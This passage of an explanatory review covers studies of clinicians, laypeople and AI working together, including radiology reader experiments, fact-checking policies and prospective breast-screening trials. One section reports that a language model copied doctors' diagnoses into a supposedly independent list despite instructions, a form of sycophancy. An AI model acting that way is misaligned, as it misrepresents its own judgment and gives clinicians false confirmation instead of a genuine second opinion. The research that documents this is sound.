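The second readers also rejected 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly, and none that a colleague had marked. These 13 are enough to explain the lower final sensitivity with the AI first (85.2% versus 90.7%). The second readers knew that the marks came from the AI in seven of these cases but not in the other six, so distrust of AI is unlikely to be the main reason. Most of the rejected cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries, and the many false marks may have made radiologists more willing to dismiss them.

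All the second readers in the experiment saw marks, so it can't show whether an independent second reading would have been better. Human colleagues influence each other too. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that British readers agreed more often when the more experienced reader went first, but it found no harm to the service's results.

### AI that revises its answer after the clinician

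In the reverse arrangement, the clinician gives an opinion and the AI uses it to revise its own answer. Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, tested this with 11 consultant radiologists, who each read 100 brain scans taken without contrast dye and predicted whether a tumour would light up after the dye was injected. The radiologists answered with the AI's help in one arrangement, while in the other the AI revised its prediction using the radiologist's answer and stated confidence.

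| Arrangement | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 69.8% |
| Radiologist with the AI's help | 74.3% |
| AI alone | 82.4% |
| AI with the radiologist's help | 84.1% |

The AI with the radiologist's help did better than either alone, which is complementarity, though the confidence intervals for the AI with and without help overlap widely. The radiologists' answers raised the AI's specificity from 72.7% to 77.9% and lowered its sensitivity from 92.0% to 91.0%. Radiologists who made the final decision did much worse than the AI alone, so they must often have given its output too little weight. Having the AI make the final decision avoids that problem, but it still takes a radiologist's time on every case.

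According to *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*, language models also improved when they received lists of possible diagnoses from clinicians, especially lists pooled from several people. However, a model could improve simply by copying from a good list, and copying would do harm whenever the list was wrong.

Everett and colleagues found signs that the AI copied from doctors, despite instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, they compared the doctors' initial diagnoses with the AI's supposedly independent list. All three of a doctor's diagnoses appeared on the list in 48% of cases when the AI had received them, and in 3% when it hadn't. This complicates the trial's comparison of the two orders, because doctors who answered first received advice that their own answers had influenced.

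Everett and colleagues link this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Developers train these models partly on human ratings, and people may rate agreement more highly than correction. A doctor who mistakes such agreement for a second opinion will become more confident without learning anything new.

A hospital can avoid this by running the AI on the case alone and saving its answer before the AI receives the clinician's opinion. The clinician can still answer first, because the software can hide the AI's answer until the clinician has responded. If the AI will then revise its answer, the hospital could test it on past cases paired with deliberately wrong clinician opinions and count how often it abandons a correct diagnosis.

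## Experiments that assign each case to the AI, the professional or both

In most of the experiments described so far, clinicians had AI output for every case. Some cases might be better left to the AI alone, and others to a clinician who does not see its output. To choose between these options, researchers have to compare the AI, unaided people and AI-assisted people on the same kinds of cases. Economists at MIT and their colleagues have done this with radiologists and with members of the public checking facts.

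### Chest X-rays with and without AI predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment with 227 radiologists that Rajpurkar, a co-author, cites in favour of separate roles. The radiologists judged chest X-rays of patients from Stanford under four conditions: the image alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. This design separates the effect of the AI from that of the history. For each finding, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs (airspace opacity) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

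Most of the radiologists (159) read each patient only once, with the conditions in random order. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, and 35 read 50 patients first without AI and then with it. The results were similar in all three groups.

Most of these findings have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five experienced chest radiologists to judge every patient from the image and the history, and counted a finding as present if the average probability the radiologists gave was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that panel.

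The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier that doesn't use clinical history. It ranked a random case with a finding above a random case without one 85% of the time, more often than 78% of the radiologists did. A formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' probability estimates reached 88%, so the two together had more information than the AI alone.

When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their probability estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy didn't improve and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

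The average combines gains and losses that cancelled out. Radiologists did better with AI when it gave a finding a very low probability, and worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. The predictions also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, and worsened the performance of those who would have been confident that a finding was absent. Extra information can't worsen the judgments of people who weigh it correctly, so the losses must come from how the radiologists used the predictions.

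### Automation neglect and signal dependence neglect

Agarwal and colleagues identified two errors. The first is automation neglect, or giving the AI's evidence too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's prediction adds new evidence that should multiply the odds by 16, giving 4 to 1, or 80%. The radiologists in the experiment gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. In the model, that weight means multiplying the odds by the fourth root of 16, which is 2, so they rise only to 1 to 2, or 33%. This is too low, but still better than 20%. Automation neglect alone therefore reduces the benefit of AI without making decisions worse.

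The second error, signal dependence neglect, can make them worse. A radiologist makes this error by treating the AI's prediction as separate evidence, even though both have looked at the same image. Suppose 10% of all patients have a finding, and a radiologist sees a faint shadow in one patient's image. Half of patients with such a shadow have the finding. The AI gives this patient a probability of 30%. A radiologist who treated that score as separate evidence would raise the estimate above 50%, because 30% is higher than the 10% rate among all patients. But of every 100 patients with such a shadow, 40 get that score, and 16 of those 40 have the finding. The radiologist should therefore lower the estimate from 50% to 40%, because 30% is a low score for a patient with this kind of shadow. The score can still be right on average, since patients without a shadow who get the same score have the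 finding less often.

But 30% is also three times the rate among all patients. A radiologist who treats it as separate evidence will take it as a sign of disease and raise the estimate, to 79% with full weight on the AI's evidence or 58% with a quarter of the weight. Either way, the estimate moves in the wrong direction. Amin and colleagues assumed this double counting in their theoretical model, and the radiology experiment provides evidence that professionals do it.

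To check this explanation, Agarwal and colleagues grouped the readings by how the second error would affect them. In 25% of readings, it would move radiologists in the right direction without overshooting, and the AI reduced their average error by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 22.5%, it would move them in the wrong direction, and the AI increased their average error by 0.042. In the rest, it would move them in the right direction but possibly too far, and the AI increased their average error by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, these effects nearly cancel out.

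Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. This doesn't fit another possible explanation, that they fear liability and so let the AI raise their suspicions but never lower them.

### Dividing the X-rays

Agarwal and colleagues then used the results to calculate who should judge each case, given the AI's prediction: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with AI. They set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varied the cost of a missed finding. They estimated from the radiologists' choices that a false alarm was half as bad as a miss.

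By Agarwal and colleagues' calculation for airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists should take part in more cases, up to 51%, and in most of those they should work without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having a radiologist read everything, the most accurate division makes fewer costly errors and saves $4.90 of the $10 in reading time. It also does better than the AI alone, so it achieves complementarity in the calculation, but the team didn't test it as a workflow.

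The result depends on the radiologists' errors in combining the evidence. If they combined it perfectly, they should always see the AI's prediction on the cases they read. They would also take part in more cases, about 79% of all cases if a miss cost $10,000.

The calculation also treats each finding separately, so it may overstate the time saved. The same may be true of the results for the router that Sun and colleagues tested. CheXpert is old, and the first version of the paper (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) predates today's AI systems. A stronger classifier could probably take over more cases.

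The expert panel could have biased the comparison in either direction. It saw the clinical history, which the AI didn't, and it may have been prone to some of the same errors as the other radiologists. If the AI found something that the whole panel had missed, the finding would have counted as an error. The main results held when Agarwal and colleagues defined the standard in other ways, including one that used only cases with a clear panel verdict, but all these standards relied on radiologists' opinions.

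### Choosing a policy from V(x)

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a method that accounts for changes in people's judgment once the AI handles the clear cases. It uses V(x), which earlier meant a person's accuracy at each AI score. Here it means the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after learning that the AI puts the probability of "true" at x. The method requires the AI to be calibrated.

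The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability x they are given. V(x) already includes the effects of their knowledge, biases and effort, so the best policy can be derived in two steps without knowing why people do well or badly at a given x.

As in the earlier deferral rule, the AI should first take every case where its own accuracy is higher than V(x). The second step is to decide how much to tell people about the cases they keep. If the graph of V(x) curves upwards like a bowl, it is best to show them the exact probability. The experiment described below found a curve of this shape, with people right about 73% of the time at x = 0.24 and 79% at x = 0.81. With equal numbers of both kinds of case, their average accuracy would be 76%. If they knew only the average probability, 52.5%, they would be right only about 63% of the time.

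To estimate V(x), Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 American adults to judge 30 statements each as true or false, based on material from Wikipedia. They could search the web and saw a calibrated probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o that each statement was true. When that probability was 50%, they were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying the AI. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide those cases and show people its probability on the rest.

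### Five policies for checking facts

In a second stage, Agarwal and colleagues tested this policy and four others on new participants, who made 80,000 judgments. Under the "traffic light" policy in the table, people saw one of only three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%). The AI alone was right on 73.3% of statements.

| Policy | Statements left to people | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
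|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, with AI help on the rest | AI probability of 33% to 69% | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automation, with no AI help on the rest | AI probability of 40% to 67% | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People with AI help on everything | All | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People with a traffic light on everything | All | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People without AI | All | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every result was within 1.6 percentage points of its prediction, although the 73.5% is simply the accuracy measured in the first stage. The largest error was for people working without AI, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements on which the AI is confident are also easier for people. If so, accuracy doesn't depend only on the stated probability, which the method assumes it does, but the error was small.

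The best policy achieved complementarity, with accuracy 1.6 points higher than the AI alone and 6 points higher than people alone. When people saw the AI's probability on every statement, they were 1 point less accurate than the AI alone.

Once the AI was deciding the clear cases, helping people with the remaining ones added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. On these remaining statements, the AI's probability is close to 50% and carries little information. People were right 62% of the time when it was 50% and 64% when it was 57%, so knowing the exact figure hardly helped. The informative predictions were on the statements the AI had already decided. When people judged every statement themselves, they had those predictions too, and AI help raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points.

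A firm that can automate the clear cases may therefore not need to show people the AI's output on the others. Leaving it out also saved time in the experiment. Averaged over all statements, people spent about 16 seconds per statement when they judged only the remaining cases without AI help, 20 seconds when they judged those cases with it, and 45 seconds when they judged every case with it.

Agarwal and colleagues also built a formula to combine each person's stated probability with the AI's. It was right 75.3% of the time, barely better than the best policy, even though it needed a human judgment on every statement.

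The fact-checkers made different errors from the radiologists. They gave the AI's predictions nearly the right weight but were too sure of their own judgment. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their underweighting of the AI's predictions would raise it by only 0.1 points. They suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice.

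A hospital would therefore need to measure V(x) with its own staff and count missed disease and false alarms separately. The method allows for separate counts, but the fact-checking experiment treated all errors as equally bad.

### The effect of a stronger AI

In an August 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the best policy for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model. They kept the V(x) from the original participants and replaced only the AI's predictions, so they didn't need a new experiment with people. The table compares the two models on 5,000 of the statements.

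| Measure | GPT-4o, no web search | GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Predicted accuracy of people with AI help on everything | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Predicted accuracy of the best policy | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, people would still judge about one statement in seven, but they would add only 0.4 points to the accuracy of the AI alone. Most of these statements are close to the thresholds, where people and the AI do about equally well. Requiring people to make every decision would lower accuracy by 3.4 points, whereas with GPT-4o it was predicted to raise accuracy slightly.

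The calculation assumes that people respond to a given probability the same way whichever model produces it. The few statements for which Sol's confidence is low may be unusually hard for people too, in which case even the 0.4 points would be too high. Some of Sol's apparent errors also come from the database. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of them and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

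Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similarly small gain on a wider range of questions, covering general knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and the majority answer of laypeople was correct on 49.9%. Choosing between the two answers by their calibrated confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%.

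People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect routing would have reached 77.8% accuracy. The rule achieved little of this gain because the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy on these questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. They improved mostly by adopting correct suggestions and rarely caught the AI's mistakes.

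### Independent judgments combined by a formula

In another arrangement, the person and the AI both judge every case without seeing each other's answers, and a formula combines them. This prevents anchoring and doesn't require people to weigh the AI's evidence.

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined 40,762 answers from doctors with answers from five language models, including GPT-4. The answers covered 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Each answer was a ranked list of up to five possible diagnoses.

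Zöller and colleagues' formula gives a diagnosis 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, multiplies the points by a weight for the accuracy of the list's source, and adds the results across sources. Suppose a doctor lists pneumonia first and a lung clot second, while an equally accurate model lists the clot first and heart failure second. The clot scores 1.5, pneumonia 1 and heart failure 0.5, so the combined answer is a clot. The researchers used some of the cases to set the weights and the rest to test the formula.

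One doctor combined with one model performed better than either alone, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor. Adding one of the two best models to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor.

The formula works because doctors and models tend to make different mistakes. Depending on the model, the models' lists omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual doctor supplied it in 30% to 38% of those. One doctor could add the correct diagnosis to a model's list in roughly 10% to 20% of all cases, although the formula would not always rank it highly. When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they rarely ranked the same wrong diagnosis first, so points tended to accumulate for correct diagnoses rather than wrong ones.

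This arrangement saves no professional time, and the gains may be smaller in practice. The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement they measured as an upper limit for ordinary care. Newer models would probably miss fewer diagnoses, so doctors would have fewer to add.

The fact-checking experiment suggests that a formula adds little to selective automation when there are only two possible answers and the AI's confidence reliably indicates its accuracy. A formula may be more useful for open-ended diagnosis, where a doctor can suggest a diagnosis that isn't on the AI's list.

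### People choosing what to delegate

A professional could also decide which cases to hand to the AI. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) compared this with having the AI decide which cases to hand to people. The experiments involved 902 people, and the task was to sort 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals, with ten possible categories for each. The AI was more accurate at this than the people were.

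The published version, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), reports that the combination beat the AI alone only when the AI did the delegating. Delegation by the AI improved results even when the people it delegated to were poor at the task. If an AI passes on only the images it would probably get wrong, people's mistakes on those images do little to lower overall accuracy.

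Fügener and colleagues taught participants the same rule, which was to keep an image if they were sure of the answer and otherwise pass it to the AI. Participants followed the rule consistently, but their results improved only slightly. They were often sure of wrong answers and unsure of right ones, so they often chose the wrong images to delegate. Reluctance to use the AI did not explain the small gain. Fügener and colleagues call the ability participants lacked metaknowledge, or knowing what you know.

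This is a problem for any workflow in which clinicians consult the AI only when they feel unsure, as Rajpurkar has proposed. Fügener and colleagues cite research suggesting that training improves metaknowledge very little. Radiologists may still have enough of it for such a workflow, since AI predictions helped them on X-rays where they were unsure.

### The 2024 meta-analysis and the role of feedback

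*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared.

| Comparison | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
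|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, when people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, when the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI help usually improved people's results, but on average people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It was common for the combination to beat both only when people alone did better than the AI. One of the studies tested the same kind of AI assistance on different tasks. In identifying birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with AI, while the AI alone was 73% accurate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with AI, while the AI alone was 73% accurate.

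Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, as AI improves, complementarity will become rarer in workflows where people make the final decision.

The meta-analysis has much less evidence on assigning work in advance, because only three of its experiments divided the parts of a task between people and the AI according to a fixed plan. Across the three, people and the AI together performed 0.22 standard deviations better than the stronger party alone, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87.

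The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis. Only 10 included conditions in which participants found out whether their answers were right. When participants had AI explanations but no such feedback, the human–AI combination performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. When they had both explanations and feedback, the combination performed 0.30 standard deviations better, although that estimate is uncertain.

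None of these studies directly compared groups with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. The fact-checking experiment is a reason for caution, because its participants saw the correct answer after every statement, yet Agarwal and colleagues found that their accuracy barely improved with practice. In cancer screening, such feedback can take years.

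## Prospective trials of AI workflows in breast screening

In a prospective trial, researchers fix the workflow in advance and apply it to women as they come for screening. Women whom only the AI flags can have further tests, which isn't possible in a simulation on old records.

The trials use two designs. In a paired trial, every woman's mammogram goes through both the usual process and the AI workflow. In a randomised trial, each woman is assigned at random to one or the other.

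### AI in place of one radiologist

ScreenTrustCAD, reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023), was a paired trial with 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and an AI system from the Korean company Lunit scored it. None of the three had access to the others' results. If any of them flagged the mammogram, two radiologists, who could now see the AI's score and marks, discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman.

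The researchers tested the AI on 6,625 older examinations and set its threshold at a score of 53.4, the level at which one radiologist and the AI would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists. Each mammogram in the trial was read three times separately, so they could calculate the result for several combinations of readers.

| Outcome | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | AI alone | Two radiologists and AI |
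|---|---|---|---|---|
| First readings by people, per woman | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Women whose cases went to discussion | 4,104 | 4,972 | 3,162 | 6,002 |
| Women recalled | 1,629 | 1,556 | 861 | 1,716 |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 | 269 |

The AI flagged 19 cancers that neither radiologist had flagged. Replacing the second radiologist with the AI gained those 19 but lost 8 that only the second radiologist had flagged, for a net gain of 11, or 4% (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%). This arrangement sent 21% more cases to discussion, but radiologists dismissed enough of them there that recalls fell by 4%. For every 100,000 women, it would require 100,000 fewer readings by radiologists and 1,562 more discussions.

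The AI alone led to 47% fewer recalls than two radiologists while detecting 4 fewer cancers, but these figures don't show what would happen if the AI really were the only first reader. The radiologists in the discussion knew whether two colleagues had already passed the case, and Dembrower and colleagues think this made them more likely to dismiss the AI's flags. Without those earlier readings, they might recall more women and find more cancers. A follow-up paper, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, reports a finding that fits this explanation. Among recalled women, cancer was more common if the AI had flagged the mammogram than if a radiologist had.

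### AI as an extra reader

The last column of the table shows the AI as an extra reader alongside two radiologists. Two later studies in Germany and Scotland both used a paired design to test the same idea.

The German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, used Transpara, an AI system made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Transpara gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Cases that scored 10 went to the consensus meeting even if both radiologists had cleared them. The radiologists saw the AI's results only at the meeting.

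In GEMINI, the Scottish study by de Vries and colleagues, the AI played no part in the usual process, in which two people read each mammogram and a third settled any disagreement. If they decided not to recall a woman the AI had flagged, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram, on which the AI had outlined suspicious areas. The AI ran at the second strictest of its four thresholds.

| Result of adding the AI | ScreenTrustCAD | German study | GEMINI |
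|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 55,581 | 15,356 | 10,889 |
| Share of women the AI flagged | 5.7% | 8.0% | 14.6% |
| Extra cases for people to review | 1,898 | 861 | 1,345 |
| Extra recalls | 87 | 149 | 55 |
| Extra cancers found | 19 | 10 | 11 |
| Increase in cancers found | 7.6% | 9.5% | 10.4% |

Cancer detection rose by similar amounts in the three studies, even though they used different software in different countries. But the German programme recalled 15 more women for each extra cancer found, compared with about 5 in the other two studies. The AI in GEMINI flagged the largest share of women, but the senior readers recalled only 4% of the extra cases they reviewed, whereas the German meeting recalled 17%. The number of extra recalls therefore depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are, as well as on the AI's threshold.

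In GEMINI, 63% of the extra reviews took no more than 30 seconds. In just over half of the cases they dismissed, the senior readers compared the image with the woman's earlier mammograms and saw no notable change. The AI didn't use earlier mammograms, so a version that did could spare people many of these reviews.

In the German study, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a slow-growing type. This raises the possibility of overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the patient. The AI also missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, four of them triple-negative, an aggressive type. These numbers are small, but they are a reason for caution about removing a human reader.

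In GEMINI, using the AI as an extra reader added 6% to the number of human readings. For their main workflow, de Vries and colleagues therefore combined the live results with a simulation in which the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman needed no recall. This workflow would still detect the 11 extra cancers and leave the recall rate almost unchanged. It would cut human readings by 31% if one person did each extra review, or by 19% if three people did. Only the extra review was tested live, so the estimated saving assumes that readers would behave the same way in the new workflow.

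### Triage to one reader or two

MASAI is the only randomised trial among the five studies discussed here. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to either double reading without AI or an AI workflow. In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms with Transpara scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

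*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a paper by an expert panel, reports that 6.4 cancers were found per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the group without AI, and that the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Recall rates were only slightly higher with AI, at 2.2% compared with 2.0% without it among the first 80,033 women, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

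Results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026, after two years of follow-up. The table uses the counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| Cancers | AI group (53,043 women) | Double reading (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers that were invasive | 75 | 89 |
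| Interval cancers that were large | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of an aggressive type | 43 | 59 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 81% | 74% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference could be due to chance. With so few cases, the true effect could be anything from about 35% fewer to 18% more. The difference was largest in relative terms for aggressive types, but that could also be due to chance. The result is still reassuring, because if single reading of most mammograms had caused radiologists to miss many more cancers, these would have started to appear as interval cancers.

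Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers within two years. Most of the other 65 were probably cancers that double reading would have found at a later screen, or that would never have caused symptoms. Without these 65, the AI group's share of cancers found at screening would be 77% rather than 81%. If the AI group has fewer cancers at the next screening round, that would suggest the extra cancers were mostly found early. Kristina Lång, the trial's lead author, expects studies of future screening rounds to clarify the long-term benefits and risks.

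### AI clearing low-risk cases in Córdoba

AITIC tested a much bigger change, in which no radiologist reads the mammograms that the AI classifies as low risk. A team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot ran the trial in the screening programme in Córdoba, Spain, between March 2022 and January 2024, with 31,301 women. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports the results.

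Each mammogram went through two processes in parallel. In the usual one, two radiologists read it without AI and without knowing each other's opinion. In the AI workflow, Transpara first assessed the risk. The workflow recorded low-risk mammograms as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's support. The low-risk threshold was high enough for the AI to clear about two-thirds of the examinations, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

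Every woman in the trial also received a standard reading, so nobody depended on the AI alone. If the AI cleared a woman whose cancer the standard readers caught, she was still diagnosed, and the researchers counted the case against the AI workflow.

The programme used both standard mammography and tomosynthesis. A standard mammogram is a flat image, so tissue from different depths overlaps and can hide a cancer or look like one. Tomosynthesis combines images from several angles into thin layers. *Deep learning in breast imaging* reports that tomosynthesis takes about 50% longer to read and is technically harder for AI. The table shows the difference between the AI workflow and standard double reading. The numbers of women come from ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*.

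| Measure | All women | Standard mammography | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 31,301 | 17,333 | 13,968 |
| Radiologists' workload | −63.6% | −62.1% | −65.5% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | +1.0 (6.3 to 7.3) | +1.6 | Stable |
| Recall rate, in percentage points | +0.7 (4.8% to 5.5%) | +1.3 | Stable |

Cancer detection rose by 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%). Recalls rose by 14.8% (95% confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%), and chance is an unlikely explanation because the whole interval is above zero. The recall rate failed the noninferiority test because the researchers couldn't rule out a rise beyond their margin. Allegretto's news report says the recall rate achieved noninferiority, but the trial's abstract says it did not.

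The percentages correspond to about 30 more cancers and 220 more recalls, or roughly 7 extra recalls for each extra cancer. Standard double reading in Córdoba also recalls between 7 and 8 women for each cancer it finds, so the extra recalls found cancer about as often as the usual ones. If the radiologists had just been recalling women more readily, the extra recalls would probably have found cancer less often.

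At the Norwegian rates that Hovda and colleagues used (one minute per reading and an hour per recalled woman), the AI workflow would save about 212 hours for every 10,000 women, but extra recalls would take up 70 of those hours. The saving would be larger with tomosynthesis, where each reading takes longer and recalls didn't rise.

All the gain in detection, and all the extra recalls, came from standard mammography. Radiologists may miss fewer cancers on tomosynthesis, leaving less for the AI to add. This version of the AI may also have been weaker on tomosynthesis. The trial's results are consistent with both explanations. Either way, they give no reason to expect the AI workflow to find more cancers in a programme that uses only tomosynthesis, although in this trial it found about as many with a third of the work.

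The increase in cancers found is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many cancers the AI cleared. It also excludes cancers that both the AI and the standard readers passed as normal, which only follow-up can reveal. Elías-Cabot's team also called for research on the legal and safety questions before programmes leave low-risk mammograms unread.

### The effect of routing and the effect of AI marks

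In AITIC's workflow, the AI cleared some cases and helped radiologists read the rest. As in the simulations, clearing cases can't by itself increase cancer detections or recalls, so the rise in both must have come from the radiologists' AI-supported readings.

A workflow could therefore find more cancers overall while missing some that standard double reading would have found. Suppose, as an invented example, that standard double reading finds 200 cancers, and the AI clears 6 of these as low risk. The workflow misses those 6, but with the AI's help radiologists find 36 more cancers among the remaining cases. The total is 230, 15% more than standard reading. If the radiologists had used the AI's help and still read every mammogram, they might have found 236. A programme that wants to find as many cancers as possible should compare clearing with this arrangement as well as with its current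 practice.

Recalls rose in AITIC, although the earlier Córdoba simulation had predicted a fall. The AI's support, which the simulation left out, could explain the rise. The mix of cases could also have contributed, because radiologists may have been more willing to recall women when about 2% of the mammograms they read in the AI workflow showed cancer, compared with about 0.7% of all mammograms.

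In MASAI, too, the additional cancers probably came from the scores and marks that the radiologists saw, because taking the second reader away from low-risk cases can't raise detection by itself. The German third-reader paper says MASAI's designers aimed for a "beneficial bias", in which radiologists make fewer needless recalls when the score is low and look harder when it is high.

In the extra-reader studies, people did their first readings without any AI output, and the extra cancers were found because of the AI's flags. An increase of 8% to 10% is therefore a reasonable estimate of what an independent AI opinion added to two human readers in these programmes. It doesn't include any effect of AI marks on how people search an image.

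Researchers could separate the two effects by randomising women to four groups, with or without AI marks and with or without routing. None of the five studies did this. The Córdoba programme did try AI support without clearing. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) covers a year of double reading in which both kinds of examination had AI support. Sossavi and colleagues pooled two before-and-after studies of concurrent marks, but the result is too uncertain to show a gain in detection.

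### What a paired trial can't show

A paired trial needs far fewer women than a randomised one. In ScreenTrustCAD, the comparison between two radiologists and one radiologist with AI depended on the 27 cancers that only one of the two methods found, 19 with AI and 8 without it. If the researchers had instead found 250 cancers in one group of women and 261 in another group of the same size, chance could easily have explained the difference.

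A paired trial can't properly compare interval cancers between the two processes. A woman whose cancer only the AI flags gets treatment, so nobody learns whether the cancer would have appeared before her next screen. The interval cancers that do appear are in women who went through both processes, so researchers can't attribute them to either process alone. Dembrower and colleagues describe this as the main limitation of their design. It also applies to GEMINI, AITIC and the German study. MASAI could compare interval cancers because each woman went through only one of the two processes.

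Pairing can also hide changes in people's behaviour. The standard readers in these studies knew that the AI, and sometimes other people, would also check the mammograms. De Vries and colleagues suggest that GEMINI's readers may have performed better than usual because they knew about the study. In AITIC, a radiologist who passed a doubtful case in one process could expect the other process might still catch it, but readers would have no such backup in a programme that actually left two-thirds of its mammograms unread.

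### Why the trials can't be ranked

MASAI had the largest rise in detection and AITIC the largest reduction in work. The programmes differed before any AI was involved, so these results don't show that either arrangement is the best.

| Study | AI software | Recall rate without AI | Cancers found per 1,000 women without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | Lunit Insight MMG 1.1.6 | 2.9% | 4.5 |
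| German third-reader study | Transpara 1.7.3 | 4.5% | 6.8 |
| GEMINI | Mia 3 | 4.5% | 9.7 |
| MASAI | Transpara 1.7 | 2.0% | 5.0 |
| AITIC | Transpara 1.7 | 4.8% | 6.3 |

Even without AI, radiologists in Córdoba recalled women at more than twice the rate of radiologists in MASAI. Where readers recall few women, as in Sweden, they may miss more subtle cancers, which leaves more for the AI to find. Women's ages and the time between screens also matter. ScreenTrustCAD included women from the age of 40, when breast cancer is rarer. The Scottish programme starts at 50 and screens every three years, so more cancers have time to develop between visits.

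The same AI score threshold can also select different cases depending on the software version. In Norwegian data, Transpara version 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. A programme that used MASAI's rule with the newer version would send more of these cancers to two readers.

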